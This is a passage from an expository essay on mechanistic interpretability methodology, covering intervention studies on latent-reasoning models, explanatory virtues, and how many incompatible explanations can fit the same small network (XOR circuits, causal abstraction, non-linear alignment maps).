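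The idea of approximate cosets also makes Wu and colleagues' control harder to interpret. Networks that add with 53 numbers can't use exact cosets, but if McCracken and colleagues are right, they use something similar. The control still shows that the interventions can't identify exact cosets, but a broader coset account might explain the results in both groups of networks.

### Interventions on latent reasoning

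In June 2026 Aswal and colleagues tested explanations that other researchers had based on patterns in language models. They studied Coconut, which had seemed to search several routes at once, and CODI. Both models feed activations called latent thoughts back in as input, and CODI is trained to compress written reasoning into them. When researchers translated CODI's latent thoughts into words, they often found the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

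The control that had filler tokens instead of feedback produced intermediate results more often than CODI did. In every model, the order of the latent thoughts also matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps. Finding intermediate results therefore doesn't favour the scratchpad explanation over one that doesn't involve CODI's special training.

Removing the latent thoughts affected the models differently. CODI's accuracy fell from 41.8 to 25.6 per cent on arithmetic but stayed at 80.0 per cent on questions that require following a chain of links. For a version of Coconut trained on a disrupted schedule, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent.

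A model that does just as well without its latent thoughts may still use them when they are present, because other parts can compensate for their removal. To check this, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one question and then on another with a different answer. During the second run they replaced some activations with those from the first, and measured how far this restored the model's original output:

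recovery = 1 − D(after replacement) / D(before replacement),

where D is the distance between the model's word probabilities and those in the first run. If D falls from 2.0 to 0.5, recovery is 0.75. On the questions about links, replacing latent thoughts restored almost nothing, while replacing the activations for the question restored most of the output. On arithmetic, replacing all the latent thoughts together had the largest effect in CODI and both versions of Coconut.

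Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions in the latent thoughts to which the model's loss was most sensitive. On the questions about links, removing these directions left accuracy unchanged. Multiplying the activity along them by large factors, up to 100, changed the answers of Coconut and the control without feedback significantly more often than multiplying it along random directions. They conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. But a direction that changes the answer when its activity is multiplied by 100 may not affect it at normal levels. Removal gives better evidence for arithmetic, where removing the sensitive directions made every model worse and removing random ones had almost no effect.

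None of these results shows what method Coconut uses to answer questions about links. Aswal and colleagues also point out that an intervention can push a model into states it never normally reaches, and that their models were small and had at most six latent thoughts.

### Would explanatory virtues have settled the dispute?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin *Evaluating Explanations* with the dispute over S₅. They propose a list of explanatory virtues, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, and combine Kuhn's criteria with several others. If E is an explanation and x the data it was built to explain, the main formulas are:

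| Virtue | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(x given E) |
| Co-explanation | log [P(x given E) / product of P(xᵢ given E)] |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) |
| Conciseness | length of E in bits, given background knowledge |
| Hard to vary | log(accuracy) − complexity is at a local maximum |

Co-explanation measures how well an explanation connects separate observations. Suppose an explanation gives each of two neurons a probability of ½ of being active and implies that they are always active together. The probability that both are active is then ½, rather than the ¼ expected if they were independent, so co-explanation is log 2. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes only make it worse. For example, adding a special case that takes 10 bits to describe but improves log accuracy by only 3 bits would lower the score. The list also includes consistency, falsifiability and appeal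 to general laws, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

They use the list to rate methods of interpretation, and compact proofs do well. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper that applied compact proofs to S₅. They don't rate the matrix and coset accounts, but we can try to, using the same list.

How accurate each account is depends on which data we count. Both predict the network's correct answers. Only the coset account predicts that the stored numbers will be constant on cosets. The matrix account predicts that each neuron will use a single representation, which the coset account explains only in part. Each account does better on the pattern its own team looked for. Neither gives definite probabilities for the weights, so nobody could evaluate the formula without adding assumptions.

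Simplicity doesn't settle which explanation is better either. S₅ has 7 basic representations and 156 subgroups, so the matrix account draws on a smaller set of objects. But it also needs a way for neurons to multiply matrices, and nobody can measure how much that would add to the explanation while the step is missing. Conciseness also depends on background knowledge, since a mathematician who knows representation theory needs fewer words for the matrix account. To rank the explanations overall, someone would still have to decide how much each virtue counts, as with Kuhn's criteria.

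Being hard to vary is more useful here. The coset account allows many different output weights, and the matrix account allows any way of multiplying matrices, so defenders of either could change these details and keep the explanation. Wu and colleagues' account fixes both the stored numbers and the output weights, apart from a few free choices such as the list a. This is a reason to prefer it to the earlier two, but it doesn't help us choose between them. In 2023 both teams could have used the virtues to see which steps were missing from their explanations. To fill in those steps, Wu and colleagues had to go back to the weights and work out which combination of matrix entries each neuron used.

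## When many explanations fit the same network

The teams that studied shuffles proposed three explanations between them, and nobody knows how many others would have passed the same tests. Researchers can test nearly every candidate explanation of a much smaller network, and they usually find that many pass.

A method for explaining networks suffers from non-identifiability if several incompatible explanations of one network meet its criteria. This is a different problem from having too little data. Suppose a sealed box contains two sets of gears. One multiplies the speed of a shaft by a, and the other multiplies the result by b. An engineer who measures the speed at both ends learns that ab = 6, but not whether a is 2 and b is 3 or the other way round. Repeating the measurement would give her a more precise value for ab, but she would have to open the box to find a and b separately.

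Researchers who study a neural network know every weight, but they can't determine which simpler description of the weights is correct. This is a kind of underdetermination, but the researchers themselves chose the criteria for judging descriptions and can change them.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of two to five neurons each. An explanation had to state the logical steps that lead to the answer and the neurons that carry out each step. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they gave different steps or assigned the same steps to different neurons.

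Some researchers first find a circuit that gives the network's answers on its own, then work out what its neurons do. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran circuits one by one in isolation and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to label every neuron in each remaining circuit with a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1". They accepted the labels if the value read from each neuron's activation always matched the result of applying its logical step to the values of the neurons that feed into it.

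Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for places in the network that match its steps. They usually rely on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. For example, one algorithm for XOR works out P, whether at least one input is 1, and Q, whether the inputs are not both 1. It answers 1 if P and Q are both true. A researcher who thinks that a certain neuron holds P can test this as follows:

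1. She runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0, for which P is true, and records the neuron's activation.
2. She runs it on 0 and 0, for which P is false and Q is true, but replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. She makes the same change in the algorithm. P is now true and Q is still true, so the algorithm's answer changes from 0 to 1.
4. She checks whether the network's answer is also 1.

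XOR has four possible pairs of inputs, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose the two runs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these 16 choices for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the intervention. This is a much stricter test than getting XOR right, because when the intervention makes the algorithm give the wrong answer for 0 and 0, the network has to give that wrong answer too.

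### How many passed

In one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started from the algorithm instead, they tried only two formulas for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

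As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The true numbers for circuits are higher, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network.

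Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four functions. Learning more functions probably leaves a network less spare capacity for alternatives. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals count some nearly identical explanations as different. Méloux and colleagues list the results for another XOR network, in which four of 56 possible formulas could be placed perfectly. Two of the four are "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are 1". These are logically equivalent and can use the same two neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, so they hardly seem to be rivals. The test did rule out the other 52 formulas.

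Other differences are harder to dismiss. One circuit in the same network has 24 consistent sets of labels. In one of its neurons, the activation is below 0.777 when both inputs are 1, between 0.777 and 0.987 when both are 0, and above 0.987 when exactly one is 1. The neuron means "not both" if a researcher puts the boundary between "false" and "true" at 0.777, but "exactly one" if she puts it at 0.987, in which case the network has already solved XOR at that point. Both labels fit every activation. The labels are ambiguous because the method allows each neuron only two values, and this one has three levels.

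### When the mapping can be anything

Each step of an algorithm may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Neither holds a, but half the sum of their activations does. If a is 5 and b is 2, the activations are 7 and 3. To change a to 1 and leave b alone, a researcher converts the activations into a and b, replaces a, and converts back, which gives 3 and −1. In general, she uses an alignment map φ, which rewrites a layer's activations h in new coordinates without losing any information, and then sets the activations to

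φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one coordinate replaced).

Researchers usually require φ to be linear, as it is in this example, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, given five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
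2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The match holds for every intervention that copies values from runs on other inputs, as in the XOR example. Texts and digital images meet the first condition. Sutter and colleagues show that language models almost certainly meet the second condition before training, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the second and third conditions can fail in some settings.

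XOR shows roughly how the proof works. The four input pairs can be numbered 1 to 4. Each pair produces different activations, so φ can convert them into several coordinates that each hold the pair's number. The researcher declares that one coordinate stands for P and replaces it with its value from another run. That coordinate now holds the other pair's number, while the rest still hold the original. For every combination of two numbers, φ⁻¹ can be defined to return activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map is then a lookup table that uses the network for little more than telling the inputs apart, and the same trick works for any other algorithm that computes XOR.

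The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, the network had to compare four lists of numbers and say whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. With linear maps, algorithms that work out these equalities matched the network's early layers much better than its third layer. With complex maps, they matched all three layers almost perfectly, so the apparent difference disappeared. An algorithm that copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were still too simple for it.

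They also used Pythia language models, which had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". They tested an algorithm that works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. Complex maps matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, but the linear map became nearly perfect only as the model learned.

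The theorem doesn't cover models with random weights, because they don't meet the fifth condition. The results on these models are separate evidence that a trained map can supply an algorithm that the network lacks. But the match was poor on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in the map's training. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model's activations.

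### What the match is evidence for

If φ can be any map, a perfect match is equally probable whether the network uses the algorithm being tested or a different one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test informative, but how informative depends on how the network encodes the variables. The percentages below are invented to illustrate this.

| How the network encodes the variables | Right algorithm passes | Wrong algorithm passes | Passing favours "right" by | Failing favours "wrong" by |
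|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Non-linearly | 10% | 5% | 2 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |

So the evidence can rank two algorithms only under an assumption about how the network encodes their variables. As with brain scans, this is a problem only if the two sides disagree about the assumption. A researcher may say that her algorithm failed because the network encodes its variables in some other way. She may be right, and repeating the test with linear maps won't show whether she is.

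Sutter and colleagues considered whether their own results could favor one explanation over another. The linear map's accuracy rose with the model's performance, which seems to suggest that the encoding is linear. They admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so the map may itself have been learning the task. A linear match is still useful because it distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one with random weights, which a match with a complex map does not. But another algorithm might also match the trained model linearly.

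### Would it take a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that there is a single correct explanation to find. They call it the ur-explanation, the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Their argument adapts one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about science: if our best theories weren't at least roughly true, it would take a miracle for them to predict new phenomena so well. They use it twice:

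1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about cases they haven't seen. This would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't correspond to patterns in the world, so each successful network contains an ur-explanation.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations in every layer, and these activations pass Harding's tests for representing something. This would be a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong, so it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

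A network's success is good reason to think it has learned something, since a network that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes do rely on memorised answers or unreliable rules of thumb. But success doesn't show that only one account of what a network learned is correct. They state that the ur-explanation is unique without arguing for this separately, and the XOR networks succeed at their task even though thousands of explanations fit them.

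Passing a test is strong evidence for an explanation only if wrong explanations rarely pass. If the 159 placements in the XOR network are incompatible, at least 158 wrong ones passed the test. Even a fairly strict test may not be enough when there are many candidates. Suppose one of 1,000 explanations is right and always passes, while each wrong one has a 5 per cent chance of passing. About 50 wrong explanations will pass along with the right one, so an explanation that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being right.

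Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that they ask for more than Méloux and colleagues did, because an explanation has to predict the activations themselves. An explanation that predicted the exact activation of the neuron with three levels would have to mention all three, and neither "not both" nor "exactly one" does. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how exact the predictions must be. A copy of the network would predict every activation perfectly without explaining anything, while anything simpler would leave something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for.

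They could still hold that the ur-explanation is unique and that people summarise it in different ways. But if two summaries both succeed, a researcher can't tell from that success which is closer to the ur-explanation. They give Nanda and colleagues' clock as an example of a faithful explanation, yet researchers still disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two. Anyone defending uniqueness would have to say when two descriptions count as the same explanation.

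### Further interventions

Some of the surviving explanations cannot be tested against each other using the network's ordinary inputs. In the circuit with 24 sets of labels, the neuron with three levels receives input from two others, which can be labelled "not both" and "neither". With the boundary at 0.777, it could be repeating "not both", or it could be computing "not both, or neither". These differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which no input can bring about. A researcher could create that combination by setting the two activations directly. The result would favour one label over the other, but it would describe the network in a state it never normally reaches.

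New inputs can test an explanation without pushing the model into an artificial state, as the unfamiliar names did when they exposed a weakness in the alignment maps. A lookup table can match an algorithm on every input used to build it, so a match on very different inputs is much better evidence.

More interventions don't help if they answer a different question from the researcher's. Joshi and colleagues sort questions about networks into three kinds, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table applies them to a model that refuses harmful requests.

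| Kind of question | Example | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them make the model refuse more often? | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of request |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular request? | Whether the same change would work on other requests |

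According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers often support claims with a weaker kind of evidence than those claims need. For instance, they remove a circuit, see that a behaviour changes and conclude that they have found the place responsible for that behaviour. This doesn't follow, because several circuits in a network can each produce the same behaviour, as in the XOR network with 85 working circuits.

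Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic about some of them. A researcher can rerun a network on the same request with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has taken it. A claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is harder to verify, because the researcher first has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

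### Restricting what counts as an explanation

Researchers can also rule out more explanations in advance. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are encoded linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and no principle determines how much weight to give each. Researchers who used probes had the same problem, since a complex probe can memorise the labels. They proposed several ways to penalise complexity but never agreed on one.

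Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity didn't single out one candidate, and they ask whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. They think it may help to require that an explanation account for the whole network, so that researchers have to show that any neurons they leave out make no difference. This requirement would count against a small circuit that works on its own but ignores other neurons that affect the answer.

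Joshi and colleagues prefer restrictions that come with a proof. Causal representation learning studies when data are enough to recover the variables that produced them. One of its methods, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. Under the method's assumptions, it provably recovers the variables that differ, though not their order or scale. Researchers still depend on theory, but they can see from the proof exactly which assumptions to check.

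### Reporting what the survivors share

If several explanations remain after testing, researchers can report all of them. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. They want researchers to say which class their evidence supports instead of picking one member. The sparse shift autoencoder is a mild case of this ambiguity, because its equivalent lists of variables differ only in order and scale, which doesn't affect their usefulness for most purposes.

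In other cases the explanations disagree about something important but may still agree about much else. For example, three of the formulas that survived in the small XOR network use the same neuron to show whether both inputs are 1. A researcher could report this without choosing among the formulas.

This seems the most honest way to present the evidence, and it resembles Boyd's proposal that scientists publish their assumptions along with their results. But it is hard to do. Nobody can list the surviving explanations of a large language model, and a list of 910,000 explanations for a network with ten hidden neurons would be of little use. Researchers can more easily look for a second explanation that passes their tests. If they find one, they know that the tests don't support the details on which the two explanations disagree.

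### Settling for prediction and control

Some researchers don't mind if an explanation isn't unique, as long as it helps them predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind about alignment maps. Makelov and colleagues objected that interventions based on such maps can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, which gives a false picture of how it works. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that it still lets people predict and change what the network does. Both claims can be true, since they concern different goals.

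Prediction and control are enough for many purposes, but even an engineer who only wants control may need to know which of two explanations is right. If she wants a model to refuse more harmful requests, she may not care which of two circuits is responsible as long as changing either one works. But she also wants the change to work on requests nobody has tried, and two explanations that are equally successful on every request tested so far can imply different things about the next one. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test examples, but the circuit proved unreliable on other inputs.
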